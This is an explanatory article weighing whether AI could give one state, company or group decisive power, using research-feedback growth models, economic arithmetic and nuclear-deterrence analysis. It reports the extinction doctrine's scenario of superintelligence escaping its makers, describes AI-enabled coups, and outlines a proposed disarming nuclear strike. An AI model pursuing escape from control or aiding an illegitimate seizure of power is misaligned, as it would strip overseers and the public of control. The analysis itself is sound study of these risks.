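# AI-enabled concentration of power and whether "AI supremacy" is realistic

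## What "AI supremacy" means and what would have to be true for it

AI supremacy is dominance that one state, company or small group of people gains through artificial intelligence (AI) and that no rival or coalition can resist. Nobody holds such a position now. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent, although almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Analysts disagree about how advanced AI will affect this distribution of power.

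Some of them expect AI to shift the balance of power suddenly and decisively, within months or a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the usual argument for this. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while by their estimate the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. They expect research to speed up enormously once the AI total rivals the human total, and they think a century of technological progress in under ten years is likely. A rival one year behind would then be as far behind as one trailing by about ten years today. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover of the world by whoever controls the best AI as one danger among many, but they do not predict that it will happen.

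Others expect intensification, in which AI mainly strengthens existing trends in surveillance, propaganda, weapons and market power. AI would still matter on this view, because a government that can read every message is harder to remove, even if it gains that ability gradually. But rivals get similar tools, and the tools arrive slowly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, and that people must then work them into practice.

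Both camps discuss much the same tools. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, names four that worry him: fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda and AI advice on strategy. He notes that drone warfare and AI surveillance already exist. His view is close to that of the camp expecting a sharp break because he anticipates far better versions of these tools, possibly held by only one side.

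### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse set the bar at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, while Rendall and colleagues set it at the level of the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Research feedback, in which AI does AI research and so speeds up its own improvement, might take a developer quickly from AGI to superintelligence. People call a very fast version of this process an "intelligence explosion".

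The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz, who examined the idea for the group Convergence Analysis). Bostrom also defined a "singleton" as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition.

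These terms are easy to confuse. A decisive strategic advantage is the capacity to dominate, which its holder might never use. A singleton is an arrangement that can have any origin, so a world government that states founded by treaty would count. AI supremacy is narrower than a singleton because it requires that one actor actually dominate and that it do so because of AI.

Entrenchment means that a ruler or group becomes nearly impossible to remove, whether suddenly or gradually. It does not require power over anyone abroad. The main reason to expect it from AI, given by Anthropic, is that authoritarian governments have been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may end that need. This could happen under intensification as well as after a sharp break.

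### Who would dominate whom

Three cases often go under the one label "concentration of power".

One state might dominate other states, which is the case Bostrom's definition fits best. Amodei imagines one country's military having sole control of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for very powerful AI. If other countries had nothing equivalent, he writes, the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice.

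A small group might instead take over its own state, without needing to conquer any other. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overrides the existing political and military authorities. These are one kind of AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power by using AI in place of human supporters.

A company might also come to dominate markets and governments. 80,000 Hours describes how a firm could grow rich enough to influence or bypass public institutions, using a fictional company called Apex AI as an example. Apex automates AI research in 2029 and wins three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees all American AI. By 2035, its systems draft most of the proposals the council sees, and its executives no longer need to seize power. Amodei points out that such scenarios are weakened by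 AI companies' lack of a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and that much of what they would have to do is illegal.

An argument for one case does not carry over to the others. 80,000 Hours notes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so a group that captured even the strongest government might still be far from controlling the world. A state could also lead the world in AI while its voters and courts kept its leaders in check.

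### Three doctrines about advanced AI

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. They also consider whether people will stay in control of the AI at all, a question that the sharp-break and intensification views leave out.

According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. This assumes that superintelligence is possible and near, with some forecasts as early as 2026 to 2029, and that automated AI research makes a small lead self-reinforcing. It also assumes that the leader can turn better AI into weapons that cheaply neutralise an opponent's defences, and that the operators keep the system under control. Amadori and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, most often for this view, along with several of Amodei's essays.

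People who hold the extinction doctrine agree about the pace and power of AI but deny that anyone will control it. They expect superintelligence to escape its makers and kill or permanently disempower humanity, in which case no human would win a race for AI supremacy. Amadori and colleagues quote the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell when describing this doctrine.

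The replacement doctrine covers everyone who expects AI to take over many human tasks without upending the order of states and markets. Some of them, including the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, are sceptics who think progress will be slow. People who hold this doctrine can still fear concentrated power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, for example, warn of an "intelligence curse", in which a state that draws its wealth from AI instead of workers loses its reason to invest in its people, much as some oil states have. Most of the intensification view belongs to this doctrine.

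The taxonomy is based on public statements, so it shows who has said what but not how many experts hold each view. Its categories also overlap, as Amadori and colleagues admit. Amodei, for example, appears under dominance for his writing on China and under replacement for an optimistic essay on science and work. Still, of the doctrines it lists, only dominance predicts that humans will achieve supremacy through AI, and that prediction depends on the optimistic assumption that they can control it.

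### From Bostrom's book to the Security Council

For some years after 2014, the idea stayed mostly among specialists. Politicians and executives spoke of an "AI race" with China, but Mateusz finds that they rarely made clear whether they meant world domination or ordinary economic competition. He identifies 2024 as the turning point. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of months could be decisive, even against a rival with nuclear weapons. He proposed that once the United States was clearly winning, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for rules against the spread of the technology. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan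 Project to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission cited no evidence that China's government was seeking AGI for decisive advantage.

By 2026 the people running the leading AI companies were warning about concentrated power, including their own. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* to 26 January and thinks its remedies are more valuable than its warnings. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the actors who worry Amodei, in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies. He calls the last an awkward thing for a chief executive to say. His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns of a "surprise seizure of power" that bypasses democratic oversight.

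In April, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that power will lie either with a small handful of companies that control superintelligence or with people in a decentralised way, and he promised to resist the first. On 23 September he and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council. According to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*, Altman named two ways AI could go very badly, loss of human control and the concentration of power in few hands. He said that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) also quotes him saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions, and reports that the United States opposed a global regulator. Rendall and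 colleagues quote President Trump's summary that month as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

These warnings describe something Amodei and Altman think is possible, but they are not evidence that it is likely. Both men see unreleased systems, which few critics do. They also sell the technology, and claiming that it could decide the fate of nations makes their product look impressive. Amodei's ranking of China at the top supports restrictions on a competitor, though he also includes AI companies, which goes against his own interest.

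### Five conditions

Mateusz separates claims that advocates of a race tend to bundle. That some AI could in theory give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage is one claim. That the United States could build it soon enough to justify the investment is a much stronger one. That American dominance would be good, and that racing is the best policy once rivals react, are further claims again. The question of realism concerns the practical claim, and for any one state it breaks down into five conditions:

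1. The state has a lead. Its AI must be clearly better than anyone else's at the time when the difference matters. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any such advantage short-lived.
2. The lead widens. Under the dominance doctrine this follows from research feedback, since the better AI also does the better research. 80,000 Hours mentions the alternative, in which the feedback fizzles and the laggards catch up.
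3. The lead converts into material power, meaning weapons, cyber operations and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments.
4. Rivals' defences and responses fail. The hardest obstacle is second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack of one's own. The paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares a sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to beat. A frightened rival might also strike before the lead matured.
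5. The state keeps its position. It must prevent theft, avoid a coup at home, keep control of its own AI and make other countries comply. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted.

All five must hold, so their probabilities multiply. Write C1 to C5 for the conditions, and read the bar as "given":

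P(supremacy) = P(C1) × P(C2 | C1) × P(C3 | C1, C2) × P(C4 | C1, C2, C3) × P(C5 | C1, C2, C3, C4)

Suppose each of the five conditions has a 60 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it. The chance that all five hold is then 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. A reader can therefore find every condition more likely than not and still think AI supremacy unlikely, and two people who differ moderately on each condition can reach very different overall estimates.

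These numbers show the structure of the claim and do not estimate its probability, since nobody has measured any of the five factors. Each factor also depends on the ones before it. If research feedback turned out to be very strong, conversion would become easier and rivals would have less time to respond, so the later factors should rise. Someone who guesses at each condition in isolation will set them too low. The opposite mistake is to assume that a strong case for widening also settles what happens to submarines.

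A coup within a state requires fewer of these conditions. The plotters need better access to AI than their country's other institutions have, but they don't need a lead over foreign laboratories, and their advantage doesn't have to grow. If the army runs on AI systems that they can capture, much of the conversion of AI capability into power has already happened. They don't have to defeat anyone's nuclear forces, but they still have to overcome domestic resistance and then hold on to power. Because fewer conditions have to be met, a coup could be a realistic danger even if world domination were not, although 80,000 Hours points out that mature democracies almost never suffer coups.

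### What kinds of evidence there are

No one has observed AI supremacy, so the evidence on each condition is indirect. Economists use growth models to work out when a lead in AI would widen, but the results depend on assumptions about how far AI can replace human researchers and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Measurements of the AI frontier show how large the gaps between companies and countries have been and how long they lasted, but they compare test scores, which don't directly measure military or economic strength.

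Analysts assess whether an AI lead could be turned into power, and whether rivals' defences would hold, by working through what an attacker would have to do, such as finding every missile submarine at once. This can expose a missing step in a plan, but nobody can test the plan in practice. Historians can describe what earlier technological leaders gained and how soon others caught up, but they have few cases, and none involved a technology that improves itself.

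Studies of deployed surveillance and weapons come closest to direct observation, and they bear mostly on intensification and entrenchment. The systems they describe soon become outdated. Persuasion experiments isolate cause and effect better than the other methods, but they are usually short and involve volunteers. Scenario exercises show how officials and experts might react under pressure, and surveys record what they expect, which can change quickly. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of the time until AGI arrives have fallen swiftly in recent years, and that many people now expect it within a decade.

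## What growth models say about whether a lead in AI widens

A state with the best AI meets only the first of the five conditions for AI supremacy. Its lead must also widen, and the usual reason to expect this is research feedback. Economists study this feedback with models they first built to explain economic growth. The models give a precise threshold for runaway progress, but published estimates of the key number fall on both sides of it.

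### How the feedback works

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a developer gets out of a given stock of computer chips. Let R stand for research effort. Then

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and δ (delta) only sets the scale. λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while at lower values they partly duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed research staff, this rate falls as A rises, so a developer that relies on human researchers has to keep hiring to maintain it.

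Now suppose AI does all the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets the amount of AI labour equal to the available chips, C, multiplied by A, because better software gets more work out of each chip. Putting R = C × A into the equation gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves, even if the number of chips stays fixed. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

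The ratio r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. At r = 1.5, one doubling of effort makes the software 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times better, and so supplies 2.8 times as much AI labour. The next doubling of effort needs only twice as much labour to happen in the same time, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.8, one doubling of effort supplies only about 1.7 times as much labour, so progress slows down.

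Fully automated AI research can still fizzle out if ideas get harder to find fast enough, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An intelligence explosion is therefore not guaranteed, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off. Even so, AI might advance a long way before progress fizzles out. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's present chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies now employ.

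### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but if software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that each year the work an AI model gets out of each chip has grown about 2.5-fold and research staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two rates, taken as logarithms, is 1.07.

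He compares this with earlier estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Several of these estimates come from older fields with longer records, such as computer chess.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Running costs of AI models, laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
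| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values for r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. Chan and colleagues, who include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, use Ho and Whitfill's central values of 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. This result depends heavily on their assumptions that r stays that high and no other bottleneck appears.

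The inputs are also uncertain. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect for yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency include both a threefold and a tenfold gain. If research effort triples each year, r is 1 with the lower figure and 2.1 with the higher one. All these estimates describe research done by people, so applying them to AI research assumes that extra AI workers contribute to research in the same way as extra people.

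Tadepalli objects to part of that assumption. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per chip on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Runaway progress requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, progress is still limited by the tasks that people must do, while improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks.

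His central figures are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with a threshold of 1 for each. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much the published evidence varies. He also finds that the answer depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

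### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI is speeding up research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. By their figures, tripling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 7 points to the index. They set r at 1, so research effort must triple for efficiency to triple again. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by roughly 15 percent.

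The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's best public models improved by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic engineers said that AI had made them about 4 times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overstated this gain, and conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger, since newer models help researchers more than older ones did.

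This conclusion depends on r being 1. If r were above about 1.8, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, a gain of 9 percent a point would be enough. On the other hand, the survey answers are overstated, which supports the conclusion. "Not yet" is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

Progress could be fast even without runaway software, because developers are also adding chips. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year. More efficient training multiplies this by about 3, and improvements made after training multiply it by about 3 again. The combined effect is equivalent to the computing power behind the best models growing more than 30-fold a year. The century of progress they expect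 within a decade could therefore happen with r below 1, as long as developers kept adding chips.

### A follower four months behind

How far a rival trails in capability depends on both its delay and the pattern of this growth. Suppose two developers follow the same path four months apart, and the leader's first doubling of capability takes four months. The table shows the leader's advantage under different assumptions about later doublings. The figures are illustrative arithmetic, not a forecast.

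| Each doubling takes | Lead at the leader's fifth doubling | Lead at the tenth doubling | Months until the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as long as the last | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold | 170 |
| As long as the last | 2-fold | 2-fold | 40 |
| 0.9 times as long as the last | 2.8-fold | 5-fold | 26 |
| 0.7 times as long as the last | 7-fold | over 100-fold | 13 |

With steady doubling every four months, a leader who is four months ahead stays 2 times ahead. If each doubling instead takes 30% less time than the last (4 months, then 2.8, then 1.96), the same four-month lead grows from a 2-fold gap to one of more than 100-fold in just over a year. Ord expects research feedback to widen gaps in this way, making a winner-take-all contest more likely.

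The steepest row also assumes faster acceleration than the central estimates of r support. Even if researchers never duplicated each other's work (λ = 1), r would have to be just over 2 for each doubling to take 0.7 times as long as the one before. An r of 1.2 corresponds roughly to the row for 0.9, where the gap is about 5-fold after two years. If researchers duplicate some work, the same r gives less acceleration.

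A single jump in speed could still open a very large gap. Ord notes that making research ten times faster would be dangerous even if it never accelerated further. If the leader went from doubling every four months to every 12 days, and the follower did the same four months later, the delay would amount to ten doublings, or a gap of about 1,000-fold.

The follower is still four months behind in all these cases. If software reaches a ceiling, the leader stops there and the follower arrives four months later. In the steepest case, with a ceiling at the tenth doubling, the leader is more than ten times ahead for only about four and a half months. AI supremacy would then depend on what the leader could do in that time, and physical work such as building weapons is slow.

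The assumption that both developers follow the same path is also doubtful. In the model, a follower with half as many chips takes up to twice as long over each doubling, so its delay grows as well. Copying shortens the delay. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends a feedback model to several developers and finds that shared improvements can make research in the whole group self-amplifying even when no single developer's research is. In that situation, a leader who stopped sharing to protect a lead would also lose part of what was speeding up progress.

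### What could stop the acceleration

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other work outside final training runs took up about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A million AIs doing research on the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for computing time. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must. Developers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and AIs might find better ways to do this, but small experiments are sometimes a poor guide to what works at full scale.

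A related worry is that better algorithms may help only if developers also have more chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case where capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, improving the algorithms further doesn't help until T grows. They cite strong evidence that past improvements have helped large models more than small ones. But this could be because developers were building ever larger models and looked for methods that suited large models. If chips became the limit, developers might look for other methods.

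If chips determine how fast AI progresses, a lead in AI will widen only as fast as a lead in chips. A state with good software but few chips would gain little from using AI to speed up AI research, and a rival with more chips could overtake it.

A separate objection is that research has diminishing returns. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, steady progress has required more and more researchers. Rendall and colleagues count the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) among the strongest pieces against the idea of an intelligence explosion. The usual reply is that r already includes diminishing returns, since β measures how much harder ideas become to find. This is correct, but it assumes that β stays constant. That value is a past average, and it could change if researchers soon run out of easy improvements or find a new approach with many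 more.

Cunningham and colleagues show how acceleration could be brief. Suppose the cost of training a model is split evenly between two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, training would still cost half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

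Tasks that only people can do might similarly slow progress. Tadepalli thinks these tasks are disappearing quickly. He combines the length of the tasks that AI can complete with the distribution of task lengths in a set of software and research tests. He estimates that each time the length AI can handle doubles, about 60 percent of the remaining human work is automated. His result assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in how long they take a person. If judgement about what to study is a different kind of skill, AI's progress on longer coding tasks is weak evidence of when it will acquire that judgement.

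Ord adds a limit that most of the equations leave out, the time each round of the loop takes. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described computers that double in speed after two years, then after one year, then after six months, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. That works only if rounds can become arbitrarily short. Chan and colleagues note that training a new model can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model in less time, but Ord doubts that such improvements alone could take progress very far.

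In his more plausible scenario, growth accelerates, then continues at a very fast but steady rate, and finally plateaus. The rate in the middle phase limits how far a follower can fall behind. If doublings never took less than a month, a follower four months behind could never trail by more than a factor of 2⁴, or 16. If doublings could take as little as two weeks, the maximum gap would be about 400-fold.

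These objections make endless acceleration unlikely, and few people who use the models expect it. They are weaker against a burst of acceleration lasting a year or two, which would be enough for a large temporary lead. No one has shown that the bottlenecks would take effect before such a burst began.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state could also pull ahead through its economy, without a sudden jump in software. More capable AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more chips, data and power stations, which lead to more capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster research to lead to explosive industrial growth. AI and robots would then do most of the work of building factories, including factories for more robots. If one country grew this way and others didn't, it could dominate the world economy without conquering anyone.

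The arithmetic is simple. Take a country with 25 percent of world output, about today's maximum. Its output is a third of everyone else's combined. To reach 90 percent of world output, it must produce nine times as much as everyone else, so the ratio has to rise 27-fold. If the country grows at rate g and the others at rate h, the number of years required is

ln 27 / ln((1 + g)/(1 + h))

Suppose the leading country grows by 30 percent a year, far faster than any large economy grows today.

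| Growth in other countries | Years until the leader has 90 percent of world output | Growth of the leader's own economy by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 14 | 41-fold |
| 10 percent a year | 20 | 177-fold |
| 20 percent a year | 41 | about 49,000-fold |

A country whose economy grows by 30 percent a year could outgrow the world within 14 years if AI does little for other countries. If the technology spreads and the others grow by 20 percent, it would need 41 years. If they catch up and also grow by 30 percent, its share of world output never changes. Diffusion therefore matters as much as the leader's growth rate. To dominate this way, the leader would have to keep other countries from getting both the AI and the machines it designs, possibly for decades. It would also have to buy few of its materials abroad, since those purchases would raise growth elsewhere.

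Physical inputs set another limit. An economy 41 times the size of today's would need vastly more electricity, metal and land, even if it used them much more efficiently. Growth of 49,000-fold is hard to imagine on Earth, so in the last row the leader would probably hit a physical limit long before it reached 90 percent. If the boom lasted only five years, with the leader growing by 30 percent a year and others by 3 percent, the leader would end up with about 52 percent of world output. After ten years it would have 77 percent. Either share would be extraordinary, but a coalition of the other countries would still have a large economy.

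So far there is little sign of such growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An industrial explosion could still happen later, because it would depend on robots and AI systems that do not exist yet. But a country growing by 30 percent a year would be very different from any country today, and its rivals would have years to notice.

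The economic loop already operates within companies. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a firm whose AI improves can earn more and buy more chips without any visible effect on the national economy. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. But investors still fund most of these companies' spending, so the loop could weaken quickly if investors lost confidence.

### Why better measurements may not be enough

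Much of the uncertainty about r comes from missing data. AI companies don't publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and Cunningham and colleagues list these figures among the most useful the companies could release. But Ord shows that even accurate measurements could not prove that an explosion was under way. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how progress responds to better AI at every future level, and measurements cover only the levels AI has already reached. An r above 1 today is evidence for acceleration, but r could fall below 1 next year, just as an r below 1 could rise above it.

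The size of a lead also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. In the feedback model, a 100-fold lead in software efficiency means that the leader gets 100 times as much AI labour from the same chips. It does not follow that the leader's weapons are 100 times better, or even that its AI can do anything that the follower's cannot do more slowly.

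Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in a narrow range of work, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A leader might then be far ahead in designing algorithms but only slightly ahead in logistics or diplomacy. They still warn that a small difference in technical skill between companies or states could become a large difference in power. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, but add that the spread of the technology could preserve existing checks on power.

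Neither claim follows from the equations, because the basic model describes only one research effort, with no rival who steals the software, buys the same chips or attacks the data centre.

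## Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

A state could use its AI lead to build the world's largest economy and best army and still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025) cites an estimate of 12,241 worldwide. These weapons are the hardest test for AI supremacy because they protect a country whose economy, army and technology are all much weaker than its opponent's.

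James Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons let a weak state deter a much stronger one, in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 volume produced with the research organisation RAND. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of the United States'. Before nuclear weapons existed, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now it can deter an invasion because it could destroy cities in response without first defeating the invading army.

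Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A country with 90 percent of the world's output might therefore fail to overthrow the government of a poor but nuclear-armed neighbour.

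### Three ways to remove a rival's deterrent

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, so the number of warheads a country has matters less than whether enough would survive an attack for it to retaliate. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also have missiles on trucks that can move between hiding places, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

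In the 80,000 Hours podcast *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discuss how AI might threaten nuclear forces. AI might help a state destroy its rival's whole arsenal in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles that the rival fires back. An attacker would probably combine these methods, so that each could make up for failures in the others.

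### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

Govind Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that AI could make such an attack possible. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six requirements for a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. The attacker must meet all of them at once:

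1. Suppress launch on warning. Many nuclear states plan to fire as soon as their sensors detect an attack, so the attacker's weapons must arrive very fast or the warning system must fail.
2. Find every missile submarine and destroy them all within minutes.
3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers that China and Russia can disperse in a crisis.
4. Destroy the silos. Their positions are known, but it takes almost a direct hit to destroy one.
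5. Intercept the missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all. Planners expected fallout from even a perfect strike to kill tens of millions of people.

Pimpale thinks that cost, more than physics, has kept states from meeting these requirements. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. A state that tries to protect itself with interceptors can't keep up, because its rival can add missiles for a tenth of what it costs to stop them. But if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defending state could keep up.

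He expects large savings because much aerospace work is office work. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, 28 to 48 percent of spending goes to research and development, and another 21 to 22 percent goes to administration. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference is the cost of design and testing, which companies have to recover from a small number of sales.

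These figures support a smaller saving than his example requires. The remaining 31 to 51 percent of the two companies' spending goes on production and launches, so if AI made all research and administration free, total costs would fall roughly two- to threefold. The tenfold cut that Pimpale thinks possible by the mid-2030s would also require production and launch costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Even then, a $10 million interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile. A price of $100,000 would require a hundredfold cut. Cheaper components and mass production might provide some of that cut, but the rival's missiles could get cheaper too, since even AI a few years behind the best would save the rival engineering work.

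Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes how the attack might go. Only the United States or China could attempt it, and neither would need superintelligent AI. The most feasible version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when the mobile launchers are in their garrisons, the bombers are at their airfields and most missile submarines are in port. Submarines near the coast would fire missiles on low, fast paths that reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while the victim's leaders would need more than 15 to assess the warning and order a reply. Very accurate missiles could carry small warheads, which by his estimate might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Interceptors would shoot down whatever the victim still managed to launch. He estimates a state would need two to five years to prepare once its AI lead was large enough.

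### Finding the submarines

A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous. Pimpale proposes to search the oceans with two kinds of satellite. Radar satellites would look for the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface in certain conditions. Satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Both would give only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines between sightings.

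The United States has tracked an adversary's submarines before. Pimpale describes how the US Navy located Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, then sent aircraft and its own submarines to follow them. In the mid-1980s, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet was confident that he knew where all the Soviet submarines were. Pimpale thinks the Navy has since lost this ability against both Russia and China.

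Winter-Levy attributes much of that success to geography and to noisy Soviet submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Its drones can't stay out for long or communicate over long distances without revealing their position. The defender could jam their signals or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

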